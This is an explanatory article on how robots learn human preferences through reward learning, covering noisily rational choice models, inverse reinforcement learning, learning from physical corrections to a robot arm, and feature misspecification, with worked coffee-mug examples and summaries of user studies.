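# How robots learn what people want: reward and preference learning in human-robot interaction

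## How a robot infers what a person wants

Reward learning is the part of robotics and machine learning that studies how a machine can infer how people want it to behave from what they do. Engineers usually give a robot its task as a reward function (or objective), a rule that scores behaviour, and the robot carries out the motion it expects to score highest. Such a rule is hard to write by hand for tasks near people. People differ on how close is too close, for example, and few could put a number on it. In reward learning, the robot instead estimates which rule would account for a person's actions. These can be pushes on a robot arm, joystick movements, demonstrations, choices between two motions, or the way the person walks or drives.

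*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) gives a standard example, in which a robot arm moves a person's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The arm carries the mug too high. The owner knows the mug would break if it slipped, so she pushes the arm down. A conventional controller gives way to the push but returns to the old height once she lets go.

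Her push is evidence that she prefers a lower path, at least at that point, but it doesn't show how long a detour she would accept to get one. She could instead guide the arm through the whole motion by hand, which would also show where she wants the mug to end up. Or she could choose between two routes, which takes almost no effort but shows only which of those two she prefers.

### Rewards as weighted features

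The path of the arm through time is a trajectory, written ξ. A feature is a measurable aspect of it, such as its length or the height of the mug above the table. If φ lists the feature values at one moment, then Φ(ξ) is their total along the whole trajectory. Each feature has a weight, a number that says how much it counts and in which direction, and θ stands for the list of weights. The reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum:

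R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

A negative weight on height makes high paths score badly. To learn what the owner wants, the robot then has to estimate only a few weights, which is why the linear form has lasted. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still use it in *Asking Smarter Questions* for an arm that carries coffee, with features for how upright the cup is, its height above the table and its distances from a laptop and from a person. But somebody has to supply the list of features first. Bajcsy and colleagues take the list as given, and if it omits something the owner cares about, no choice of weights will express her wish. Some methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network that learns to score motions directly, but they need far more data.

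### The noisily rational model

To get from an act to the weights, the robot needs an assumption about how people choose. If it supposed that they always choose the best option, a single slip would rule out the truth. Most methods suppose that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that rises exponentially with reward:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ))

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely and the choice carries no information. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Psychologists and economists use the same formula, which they call Boltzmann-rational. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person who settles for "good enough". Of all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within a fixed margin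 of the best, the formula describes the one that adds the fewest assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

The probability of preferring one of two trajectories follows directly. With only A and B on offer, the probability of B is its own exponential divided by the sum of the two:

P(B over A) = exp(βR(B)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(B) − R(A))))

At a given β, the probability that a person picks one route over another depends only on the difference between the routes' rewards. Suppose the owner's weights are −1 on path length and −2 on height. Route A is short and high, with length 1.0 and height 0.5, so its reward is −1.0 − 1.0 = −2.0. Route B is longer and lower, with length 1.2 and height 0.2, so its reward is −1.2 − 0.4 = −1.6. B's reward is higher by 0.4. The owner picks B with probability about 0.60 at β = 1, only slightly above chance, and 0.88 at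 β = 5.

The robot sees the choice and has to infer the weights, so it uses the formula in reverse. Suppose it considers two theories equally likely: the owner has the weights above, or she cares only about length and her weight on height is 0. Under the second theory, A scores −1.0 and B scores −1.2, so she would pick B with probability 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.27 at β = 5. When she picks B, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each theory's prior probability by the probability of her choice under that theory, then rescales the results so they sum to one. The probability that she cares about height rises from 50% to 57% if β is 1, and to 77% if β is 5.

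How much the robot learns from the same answer therefore depends heavily on β, which the designer normally has to guess. The person's choices alone cannot determine β, because β and the weights θ enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. Designers therefore fix either the scale of the weights or β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods leave β to the designer, and that a wrong value can bias the learning or lose part of the signal. Its gridworld experiments tested every combination of four β values for the demonstrator and the same four for the learner, and found that the damage depended on the amount of data as well as on the mismatch.

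Using a single β also assumes that a person is equally careful about every feature. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. Setting a feature's β to zero assumes that the person did not attend to it, so her answer gives no information about its weight. In a study with 12 participants, who answered ten comparisons per task, they told people before each task's questions which feature the robot was unsure about. This significantly improved the reward that the robot recovered. In simulations where only one feature had been badly taught, performance peaked after a few questions focused on one feature and then declined, because answers about one feature give no information about how to balance it against the others.

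### One model for many signals

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to pushes and button presses by treating each as a choice among things the person could have done, and matching each option to a robot motion. In a comparison, the options are the two routes shown. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown. In a push, they are all the pushes the person could have given, each translated into the robot's planned path with a smooth bend in it. Switching the robot off counts as preferring a path that stops immediately to the one the robot was about to complete. The designer has to imagine most of these options, and if they are wrong, the inference will be wrong too.

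When β is very large, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must score at least as well as every alternative. In the example, choosing B over A means that the owner's penalty per unit of height must be at least two thirds of the penalty per unit of length. One comparison divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one part. A demonstration is chosen over many alternatives at once, so it adds many such constraints.

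In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) computed how much of the weight space remains possible after each type of feedback. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region and emergency stops the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons eventually rule out the most because they can rank any two trajectories, including bad ones that nobody would demonstrate.

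That calculation leaves out how much effort each piece of feedback takes. Merker and colleagues set ratings from their comparison study beside those from an earlier group of 12 people who had taught by kinesthetic demonstration, moving the arm by hand. Physical demand on a standard workload questionnaire averaged 31.7 for the demonstrations and 3.8 for the comparisons. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, 17.4 against 24.2, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

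### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. An early approach was to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's. If the true reward is linear in those features, such a policy does as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. But many policies produce the same totals, and matching alone doesn't determine which one to choose.

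*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolved this with a principle from statistical physics. The method chooses the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those matching the observed totals. This distribution spreads probability as evenly as the match allows, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to fit the data. Where actions have predictable results, it is the noisily rational model with β absorbed into the weights, so the probability of a path is exp(θ·Φ) divided by the sum of exp(θ·Φ) over all paths.

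The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights and works out which paths the model predicts. It compares the average features of those paths with the average features of the demonstrations and changes each weight in proportion to the difference. If the owner's demonstrations have an average height of 0.2 and the model predicts 0.35, the difference is −0.15, so the weight on height becomes more negative and the next predicted paths run lower. The process stops when the averages agree. Listing every path would take too long, so the algorithm works backward from the possible end points and then forward from the start to calculate how often the predicted paths visit each place.

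Ziebart and colleagues tested this on drivers rather than robots. They recorded over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, and described each route with 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They trained their model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from start and destination alone. On average, 78.8% of the predicted route's distance overlapped with the real route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always takes the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival method.

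The maximum-entropy model beat that rival by about one percentage point. Its larger advantage was in the probabilities it gave to whole routes. The rival splits probability at each junction, so if two of three equally good routes share their first turn, it gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. The 2008 method relied on an approximation for random outcomes, such as a gripper slipping. Its successor, maximum causal entropy, handles them properly, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation in the field.

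### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Learned weights that predict drivers' routes well may still differ from the drivers' own. If every weight is zero, all routes are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this trivial case and two others. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and two meaningfully different rewards may lead to the same best behaviour in the situation at hand. For example, if the owner only demonstrates in an empty kitchen, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether it should stay far from people or ignore them, because it would carry the mug the same way in both cases.

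Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward each kind of data can never detect, even in unlimited quantity. One is potential shaping. Pay the robot a bonus for every step toward the table and charge it the same amount for every step back. On any route from cabinet to table the bonuses add up to the same total, so the ranking of routes stays as it was. (Where later rewards count for less, the bonus needs a matching adjustment.)

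Noise in a person's choices helps a robot infer how strongly they prefer one option to another. If a person who prefers B to A never errs, the robot learns only the order, but if a noisily rational person picks B in 60% of many repetitions, it can also infer the size of the gap. In the worked example at β = 1, that gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Skalse and colleagues stress how much this inference depends on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data, and real people neither follow an exact noise model nor provide infinite data.

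Often the ambiguity does no harm. A robot that will keep doing the same task in the same kitchen needs only some reward that leads to the right motion, and most kinds of data are enough to find one. The ambiguity can cause trouble when the surroundings change. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different effects in the new setting, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can assign any value to those actions. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, so it describes a worst case.

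Varied teaching helps a robot identify the reward a person has in mind. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that a robot cannot identify the reward from one task, however long it watches. But if two rewards agree on the best behaviour in every possible task, they can differ only by a constant, which does not change that behaviour. Larian and colleagues build on this idea with an algorithm that first picks environments that expose different parts of the reward, then picks the feedback to collect in each. With equal budgets, the rewards it learned did better in unseen environments than rewards learned from uniformly spread teaching.

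### Planning with a hidden objective

So far the robot has watched and learned before acting. The arm with the mug has to do all three at once. Bajcsy and colleagues describe its situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the current state. The robot knows the position and speed of its arm but not θ, the owner's weights. It treats her pushes as observations. Assuming that she is noisily rational, some pushes are more likely under some weights than under others, so after each push the robot updates its belief b(θ), a probability for every candidate set of weights. The reward includes a penalty on the owner's effort, so the robot should not count on her to do the work.

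A full solution of a POMDP would tell the robot when to act on its current belief and when to act just to learn more, but computing one takes too long for an arm in motion. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) cites a toy problem with four state dimensions that recent solvers could not solve exactly within a second. A seven-joint arm has 14 state dimensions, not counting the hidden weights, and it must respond to a push in anywhere from milliseconds to a second.

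The usual shortcut is QMDP, which Bajcsy and colleagues trace to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The robot plans as if it will know θ for certain after the next step. For each candidate θ it computes the value of an action followed by perfect behaviour, then averages these values according to its belief:

Q(x, u, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u, θ) dθ

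Here x is the state of the arm and u is the action. Each term is an ordinary planning problem with a known objective, which is far easier to solve. The robot keeps updating its belief as real pushes arrive.

The QMDP shortcut can make a robot wait indefinitely when it should ask a question, as the two-route example shows. Suppose the robot is again 50% sure that the owner cares about height. Route B has an expected reward of −1.4 and route A of −1.5. If the robot knew the truth, it could always take the right route, for an average reward of −1.3. Suppose it can also ask her, which lowers the reward by 0.05, or wait a moment, which lowers it by 0.02. If she answers reliably, asking is the best option, with an expected reward of −1.35. But QMDP assumes that the robot will learn the answer whatever it does, so it values asking at −1.35 and waiting at −1.32, and the robot waits. Waiting gives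 it no new information, so it makes the same choice at every step and never asks.

A robot has much less need to seek information when people volunteer it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) applies QMDP, which never acts just to gather information, to a robot that a person steers. It justifies this by noting that the user gives input all the time, so the robot learns without trying to. The owner with her hand on the arm is in a similar position, since she will push again if the mug is still too high. The argument fails for comparisons, where the person gives no information until the robot asks a question. Methods that use comparisons therefore explicitly choose questions by how much the answers would reduce the robot's uncertainty.

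### What is particular to robots

The taxi study used about 13,000 trips that drivers made as part of their normal work. A person teaching a robot arm has to give each push or answer deliberately, and gets tired. Merker and colleagues therefore stop at ten questions per task, and the first few matter most. Models of the person also include effort for this reason. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the noisily rational user weighs progress toward a goal against the exertion of steering there, so a weak input may reflect either reluctance to make the effort or satisfaction with what the robot is doing.

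Physical corrections can also include changes the person didn't intend. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down to lower a mug may accidentally tilt the mug too, and the robot measures only the combined force. It has to interpret that force while still moving, because the correction applies to the rest of the current motion. If it misinterprets the force, it acts on the mistake right next to the person teaching it.

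Safety limits the questions that a robot can ask. To find out how much someone minds a cup passing over a laptop, an informative query has to include a motion where the cup does so. Merker and colleagues showed participants the motions in simulation because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe without a filter. With a filter, people would see only acceptable motions, and a reward model calibrated on those alone gives too high a score to behaviour that people reject.

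## Learning from physical corrections to a robot arm

Robot arms that work near people often run impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. At each moment the controller sets the torque u at the joints according to how far the arm is from the plan:

u = K(q_plan − q) + B(q̇_plan − q̇)

Here q is the position of the joints, q̇ is their velocity, K is the stiffness of the spring and B is the strength of the damper. The spring pulls the coffee mug back to its old height when the owner lets go. A low stiffness makes the arm easier to push and safer to touch, but the plan stays the same, so she would have to hold the arm down all the way to the table.

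Bajcsy and colleagues kept this controller but changed the plan it follows after each push, while the arm was still moving. The 2021 article by Losey and colleagues adds simulations, a rule for handling changes the person did not intend, and a second user study.

### From a push to a new plan

The arm starts with an estimate of the weights, θ, and follows the path that scores best under that estimate. When the owner pushes, the robot first converts the torque into a guess at the whole path she wanted, the intended trajectory:

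intended = planned + μA⁻¹U

U lists the push at every moment of the motion and is zero except at the present moment. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend over neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly while its start and end stay fixed. Without this spreading, only the point she pushed would move. Bajcsy and colleagues note that preferences about timing, such as a slower approach to the table, would need a different way of inferring the intended path.

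The robot then adds up the features along both paths and shifts the weights by the difference:

θ′ = θ + α(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. A feature's weight goes up if its total is higher on the intended path and down if its total is lower. The robot then replans with θ′, and the impedance controller starts to track the new path. The cycle repeats at every time step in which the owner pushes, so one long push can produce a series of updates.

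Losey and colleagues have the robot replan the whole path from start to goal each time, even though the arm has already covered part of it. If every new plan began at the arm's current position, the spring would never stretch and the owner would feel no resistance. She needs that resistance to tell where the arm is heading and whether to keep pushing.

Coactive learning uses the same update, but the user slightly improves the robot's plan between attempts, so the correction changes the next attempt rather than the rest of the current one.

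*Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) avoids replanning, which is the slow step. Its method describes the motion with a few adjustable parameters, such as the centre and radius of a stirring movement, and the person's torque changes them directly. In simulation, the method updated the path every 0.022 milliseconds, compared with 86.3 milliseconds for replanning, and had a similar error. It also worked when the simulated person responded to the arm's current position instead of its planned path. In that case, the total cost was 24% of the total for a controller that yielded without learning, compared with 15% when the person behaved as the method assumes.

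Losey and colleagues counter that a reward learned from a correction carries over to other parts of a task. For example, if someone pushes the robot closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table later on the route.

### Where the update rule comes from

Bajcsy and colleagues derive this intuitive rule from the POMDP described in the previous section, using four approximations. One is QMDP, under which the robot never moves just to provoke a push. Another replaces the belief with the single most probable set of weights, so the robot does not track how uncertain it is.

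The third approximation concerns what the person is choosing between. The noisily rational model would have the owner choose a torque according to how well the rest of the task could go after it. To judge one torque this way, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every candidate θ. The intended trajectory avoids this, because the robot can score a complete path by adding up its features. The model now supposes that she picks a path with a high reward that does not stray far from the plan:

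P(intended | planned, θ) ∝ exp(R(intended) − λ‖intended − planned‖²)

The constant λ stands for her reluctance to make an effort, since a larger bend takes a harder push.

To turn this expression into a probability, the robot has to divide it by a total over every path she could have wanted, which is an integral with no simple answer. The last approximation, Laplace's method, replaces the exponent with a quadratic curve around the robot's own plan, and an integral of that form has a known solution. The result is:

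P(intended | planned, θ) ≈ exp(R(intended) − R(planned) − λ‖intended − planned‖²)

Since R is the weighted sum θ·Φ, the logarithm of this probability contains θ only in the term θ·(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)). The effort term does not depend on θ and drops out. On its own, the remaining term would grow without limit as the weights grew, so the robot also needs a prior that holds the weights near their starting values θ₀. Bajcsy and colleagues use a bell curve with variance α. If the pushes are independent of one another, the most probable weights are those that maximise:

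θ·Σ(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2α)

where the sum runs over all pushes so far. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + αΣ(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)), which is the update rule applied once per push. The learning rate thus has a meaning. A designer who is very unsure of the starting weights should choose a large α, and the arm will then change its behaviour after a light push.

Losey and colleagues measured the effect of the shortcuts in a simulation small enough to solve more fully, with a point robot moving in a plane and two candidate values for one weight. Regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path, was 0.62 on a normalised scale for the fast method and 0.55 for the fuller QMDP solution. A controller that never learned did much worse than either. In another simulated task, where the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop, the arm needed four corrections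 before it followed the preferred path unaided. An arm that bent its path at each push without learning any weights needed more corrections.

### Unintended learning

Suppose the robot starts with θ = (−1, 0), where the first number is the weight on length and the second the weight on height. It looks for the shortest path and ignores height. Its planned path has length 1.0 and height 0.5. The owner pushes down, and the intended path has length 1.1 and height 0.3, so the feature difference is (0.1, −0.2). With α = 2, the new weights are:

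- length: −1 + 2 × 0.1 = −0.8
- height: 0 + 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4

The robot has learned to stay low, as she wanted. It has also learned to put less weight on keeping its path short, which she didn't ask for, because the lower path happened to be longer and the update rule treats every difference between the two paths as intentional.

With only two features, the error is small because the choice of path depends only on the ratio of the weights. The robot will now accept 0.5 units of extra length to get one unit lower, instead of the 0.4 it would have accepted if it had left the length weight alone. A third feature, such as the mug's tilt, makes the problem worse. If a downward push accidentally tilts the mug, the robot learns that tilting is acceptable, and the owner has to push the arm again to correct that.

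Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To prevent it, they assume that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. Ideally, the robot would consider each weight in turn, compute how the best path would change if that weight changed, and pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. That takes too long while the arm is moving, so they also assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature. The robot can then pick the feature that differs most between the two paths. In the example, that feature is height, so the robot changes only the height weight, and the result is (−1, −0.4).

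The remedy depends on how the designer scales the features. If the designer measured height in metres and length in centimetres, length would nearly always seem to have changed most. Losey and colleagues therefore normalise the features to the same sensitivity.

It can also slow the robot's learning. With the weights (−0.8, −0.4), the old path and the intended one both score −1.0. With (−1, −0.4), the old path scores −1.2 and the intended one −1.22, so the old path is still slightly ahead. A second identical update brings the weight on height to −0.8, and the intended path then scores higher.

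In simulation, updating every weight and updating one weight at a time worked equally well when the simulated person corrected the arm perfectly. Losey and colleagues then simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup toward their own body while lowering it. This person had to correct the arm in 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and in 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

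### Two studies with the JACO2 arm

Bajcsy and colleagues compared learning from corrections with plain impedance control in a study of ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. The robot was a Kinova JACO2, an arm with seven joints. It carried a cup to a goal in three tasks, letting the cup tilt in one, carrying it too high in another, and passing over a laptop in the third. The researchers chose the objective themselves, showed participants the desired path, and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Everyone did each task twice with each controller, and the researchers varied which controller came first.

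With the learning arm, people applied less total force, spent less time touching the arm and got a result closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). The test statistics suggest that the analysis treated the 120 trials almost as if they were independent, though they came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because force and contact time fell in each of the three tasks.

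Participants also rated both arms on seven-point scales, on which higher is better.

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The gains in the top three rows are large, but the comparison arm always returned to the wrong path, so it was bound to score badly on whether it understood its user. The last two differences were not significant. One participant said that after a hard push the learning arm "would seem to fall into another mode". An arm that always returns to the same path is easy to predict, even if the path is wrong, whereas the learning arm replans its whole path without showing the person why.

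This study could show little about unintended learning because the arm had only one weight to learn in each task. The follow-up by Losey and colleagues gave the arm two weights, one for the cup's angle and one for its height above the table. Of the twelve participants, eleven had technical backgrounds. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other both were. Each person taught an arm that updated both weights at once and an arm that updated one at a time, and the researchers told them which was which.

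When both features needed correcting, the one-feature rule gave final weights significantly closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, the rule preserved the cup's angle better, but the robot learned the height significantly worse. This is probably because an accidental twist sometimes changed the angle more than the height, so the robot attributed the push to the angle and learned nothing about the height.

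In both tasks, the one-feature arm made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what it had learned. The arm's motions during the study were about equally good under the two rules, and people pushed about as hard and for about as long. The benefit was therefore mostly in the final weights. These would matter if the arm used them for its next task, but neither study tested that, and Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when a robot should reuse a learned objective on a new task.

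Both studies also gave the arm exactly the features that mattered. If a person pushes the arm for a reason those features don't cover, it will still attribute the push to one of them.

### Corrections that only make sense together

The derivation assumes that each push is independent of the others given the weights. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which that assumption fails. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag toward a wet part of the table. The owner wants it on the dry side, without squeezing or stretching the bag, but can only push one arm at a time. Pushing one arm toward the dry side deforms the bag until the other arm follows. A robot that learns from the first push alone infers that the shape of the bag does not matter.

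Alternatively, the robot can wait until the owner has finished correcting it and compare only the final path with the original. It then learns nothing during the task, and the final path may still contain stretches where the bag was out of shape, because the owner could not correct both arms at once.

Li and colleagues instead score the sequence of corrections as a whole. They add up the reward of every path the corrections produced, counting recent paths more heavily, and subtract the person's total effort. For each candidate set of weights, they compare this score with the best score anyone could have reached with the same number of corrections. If the weights are right, a sensible person's corrections should come close to that best score. Finding the best score is slow because it involves choosing both when to push and how hard, so the robot computes it in advance for a limited set of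 candidates and stores the results.

In one experiment, nine people pushed two real robot arms, five times each. The robot had to pick the right objective from three candidates.

| Method | Correct objective identified |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82% |
| Final path only | 53% |
| Each push independently | 31% |

Treating the pushes as independent did no better in this task than guessing, which would give 33%. The researchers chose the task to show this problem, and the size of the gap depends on how closely the corrections are linked. In a simulated navigation task with 15 participants steering robots with arrow keys, learning from the final path worked about as well as learning from the whole sequence when there was one robot, but much worse when there were two. A single arm carrying a mug is closer to the one-robot case. The method also needs a short list of possible objectives in advance,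 whereas the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues can move the weights to any value.

### Adding corrections to demonstrations

Corrections can also be combined with demonstrations. In learning from demonstration, a person first shows the robot the task, usually by kinesthetic teaching, and the robot learns to reproduce it. A short demonstration may be easy to give, but long ones tire people and let errors accumulate. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (2025)* therefore starts with a single demonstration, after which the person makes small local corrections while the robot performs the task. The person only has to nudge the arm back to a part of the movement the robot has already learned, and the robot continues from there.

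Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons, in *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, examined what a robot should learn from each correction. Their robot represents a task as a map of how much time to spend in each region, which it builds by averaging demonstrations. The average can also include examples of what not to do, with a negative weight. When someone pushes the arm, the robot adds the altered path to the average as a good example. The researchers compared three versions. The first added only the altered path. The second also counted the motion just before the push as a bad example. The third added the next second and a half of the robot's planned motion as another bad example.

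They compared the versions on a robot arm that delivered a cup and wiped a whiteboard, using five examples each time, which could be demonstrations or corrections. With five demonstrations alone, the cup tilted by more than 20 degrees. One demonstration and four corrections reduced that error by over 30% when the robot used only the bent path, and by nearly 50% when it also used the bad examples. In the wiping task, the version that included the planned motion left about half as much of the board uncleaned as demonstrations alone. Corrections probably helped because they came where the robot was failing, while a fifth demonstration mostly repeats the first four.

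This supports the subtraction of Φ(planned) in Bajcsy and colleagues' older update rule, which also uses the robot's own plan as a bad example. The subtraction assumes that the intended path was better than the planned one, but not that it was ideal. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, make that assumption explicit by turning each correction into a comparison in which the corrected motion is preferred to the rest of the robot's plan. They trained a neural network on such comparisons from 876 corrections by 120 people. These comparisons were particularly good for inferring a person's goal, while comparisons drawn from the motion before the person stepped in were better for forecasting when people would correct the robot.

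People sometimes correct a robot whose plan was fine, and those corrections can mislead it. In a preliminary study, Pang and colleagues had eight people watch a robot arm and correct its programmed mistakes. Some runs, mixed in at random, had no mistakes, yet people spent about as long correcting them as the faulty ones. Pang and colleagues suspect that participants had begun to expect errors. An arm that learns from every push would have treated those good motions as bad examples.

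*When, Where, and What to Correct (2026)* relies less on the exact motion a person makes. It starts with a trained policy and uses human corrections to recognise situations in which the policy needs adjusting and to find the combinations of joint movements that people use to adjust it. The robot then practises within those limits and learns the size of the adjustment from a task reward instead of copying the person's movement. The detector that recognises these situations has to be trained on the moments just before a person steps in. In ten unassisted runs of the original policy, a detector trained on those moments responded every time, while one trained on moments during corrections never did. This approach tolerates clumsy corrections, but it needs a reward that already measures success, so it suits a task such as inserting a plug better than learning a preference such as how far to stay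 from a laptop.

### Changing the surroundings instead of the arm

All these methods have to work out which of several changes the person meant. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and alters its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene in extended reality (a virtual scene seen through a headset) until the motion is acceptable. Path length, posture, height and every other feature of the motion itself stay the same, so their differences in the update rule are zero and only the laptop can explain the edit.

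People can also use edits to express preferences that they can't express with a push, such as keeping one object on the table away from another. They can swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the contents matter. But an edit gives little information about how strong a preference is. Someone who moves a laptop out of the way has not shown how long a detour she would accept to avoid it. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could stop editing at the exact point where the motion becomes acceptable, which would give some information about that trade-off, but they have not yet tested the idea. They see scene edits as a complement to pushes, which are better for teaching preferences about the motion itself.

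The experiments compared neural networks that learned a "keep away from the laptop" feature from sequences of either arm positions or object positions. In one scene, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop, and every network trained on arm movements learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the training data came from moving the laptop, a network that received the distance and direction from the gripper to each object learned something close to the right feature. Networks that were not given this information learned to avoid too wide an area.

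Those networks did better on a preference that applied only when the robot was carrying an open cup. For that test, Ngui and colleagues used arm movements with an open cup, plus movements with a closed cup that they labelled as showing no preference. The researchers generated these examples themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether people would think to move the laptop when the arm is within reach.

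## Corrections the robot has no features to explain

Misspecification occurs when the robot's list of features leaves out what the person wants. The update rule in the previous section still changes the weights after every push, so more corrections can make the robot worse.

Suppose the robot scores only path length and height, and already has the coffee mug owner's true weights of −1 and −2. It correctly takes the low route B from the earlier example, but it holds the mug at an angle, and tilt is not one of its features. The owner twists the gripper to level the mug, lifting the arm a little as she does. The intended path is as long as the planned one but 0.2 higher, so with α = 2 the weight on height moves from −2 to −1.6. The new plan still tilts the mug, so she twists the gripper again.

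| Corrections so far | Weight on height | Score of low route B | Score of high route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −1.60 | −2.00 |
| 1 | −1.6 | −1.52 | −1.80 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −1.44 | −1.60 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.36 | −1.40 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −1.28 | −1.20 |

After four corrections the robot switches to the high route, which she likes less, and the mug is still tilted. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because height is the only feature on the list that changed. Keeping a full belief over the weights doesn't help either, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the candidate weights, even when all of them are wrong.

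*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2024) reports the same decline with comparisons. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people whose rewards depended on three features. An existing method, DemPref, learned the weights of those features from one demonstration and then ten comparisons. When the researchers removed one feature from DemPref's list, the robot's path got worse as it received more answers, because the method treated every answer as evidence about the remaining two.

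### Estimating how well any weights fit

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate whether any of its candidate weights can explain what the person did. They do this with the rationality coefficient β, which designers normally fix in advance. Their robot infers β together with the weights:

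b′(θ, β) ∝ P(input | θ, β) b(θ, β)

Fixing the length of the weight vector θ at one makes values of β comparable. If some weights explain the person's input well, the robot's belief concentrates on those weights with a high β. If none do, every candidate fits best with β near zero, and the belief about the weights barely changes. Depending on the task, the robot can then ask what the person meant or ignore the input and continue.

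They first tried this on demonstrations, where the robot has time to compute the belief afterwards. Twelve people guided a JACO arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep clear of the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the belief spread evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

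From a different starting position, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of those paths alone, the robot mistakenly inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all twelve demonstrations lowered its confidence, because the other paths did not avoid the laptop.

Corrections need a faster method, since the arm is moving. Here the robot asks how efficient the push was. It computes the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by as much as the real push u did. The estimate of β is then:

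β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of joints and λ is the weight on the person's effort. If the owner pushes straight down to lower the mug, u and u* are almost the same and β̂ is large. When she twists the gripper, most of her effort goes into the tilt, and a light lift would have raised the arm just as far. Take seven joints, λ = 1, and a light lift whose squared size is 1. A twist of squared size 9 gives β̂ = 0.44, while a slightly crooked lift of squared size 1.2 gives 17.5.

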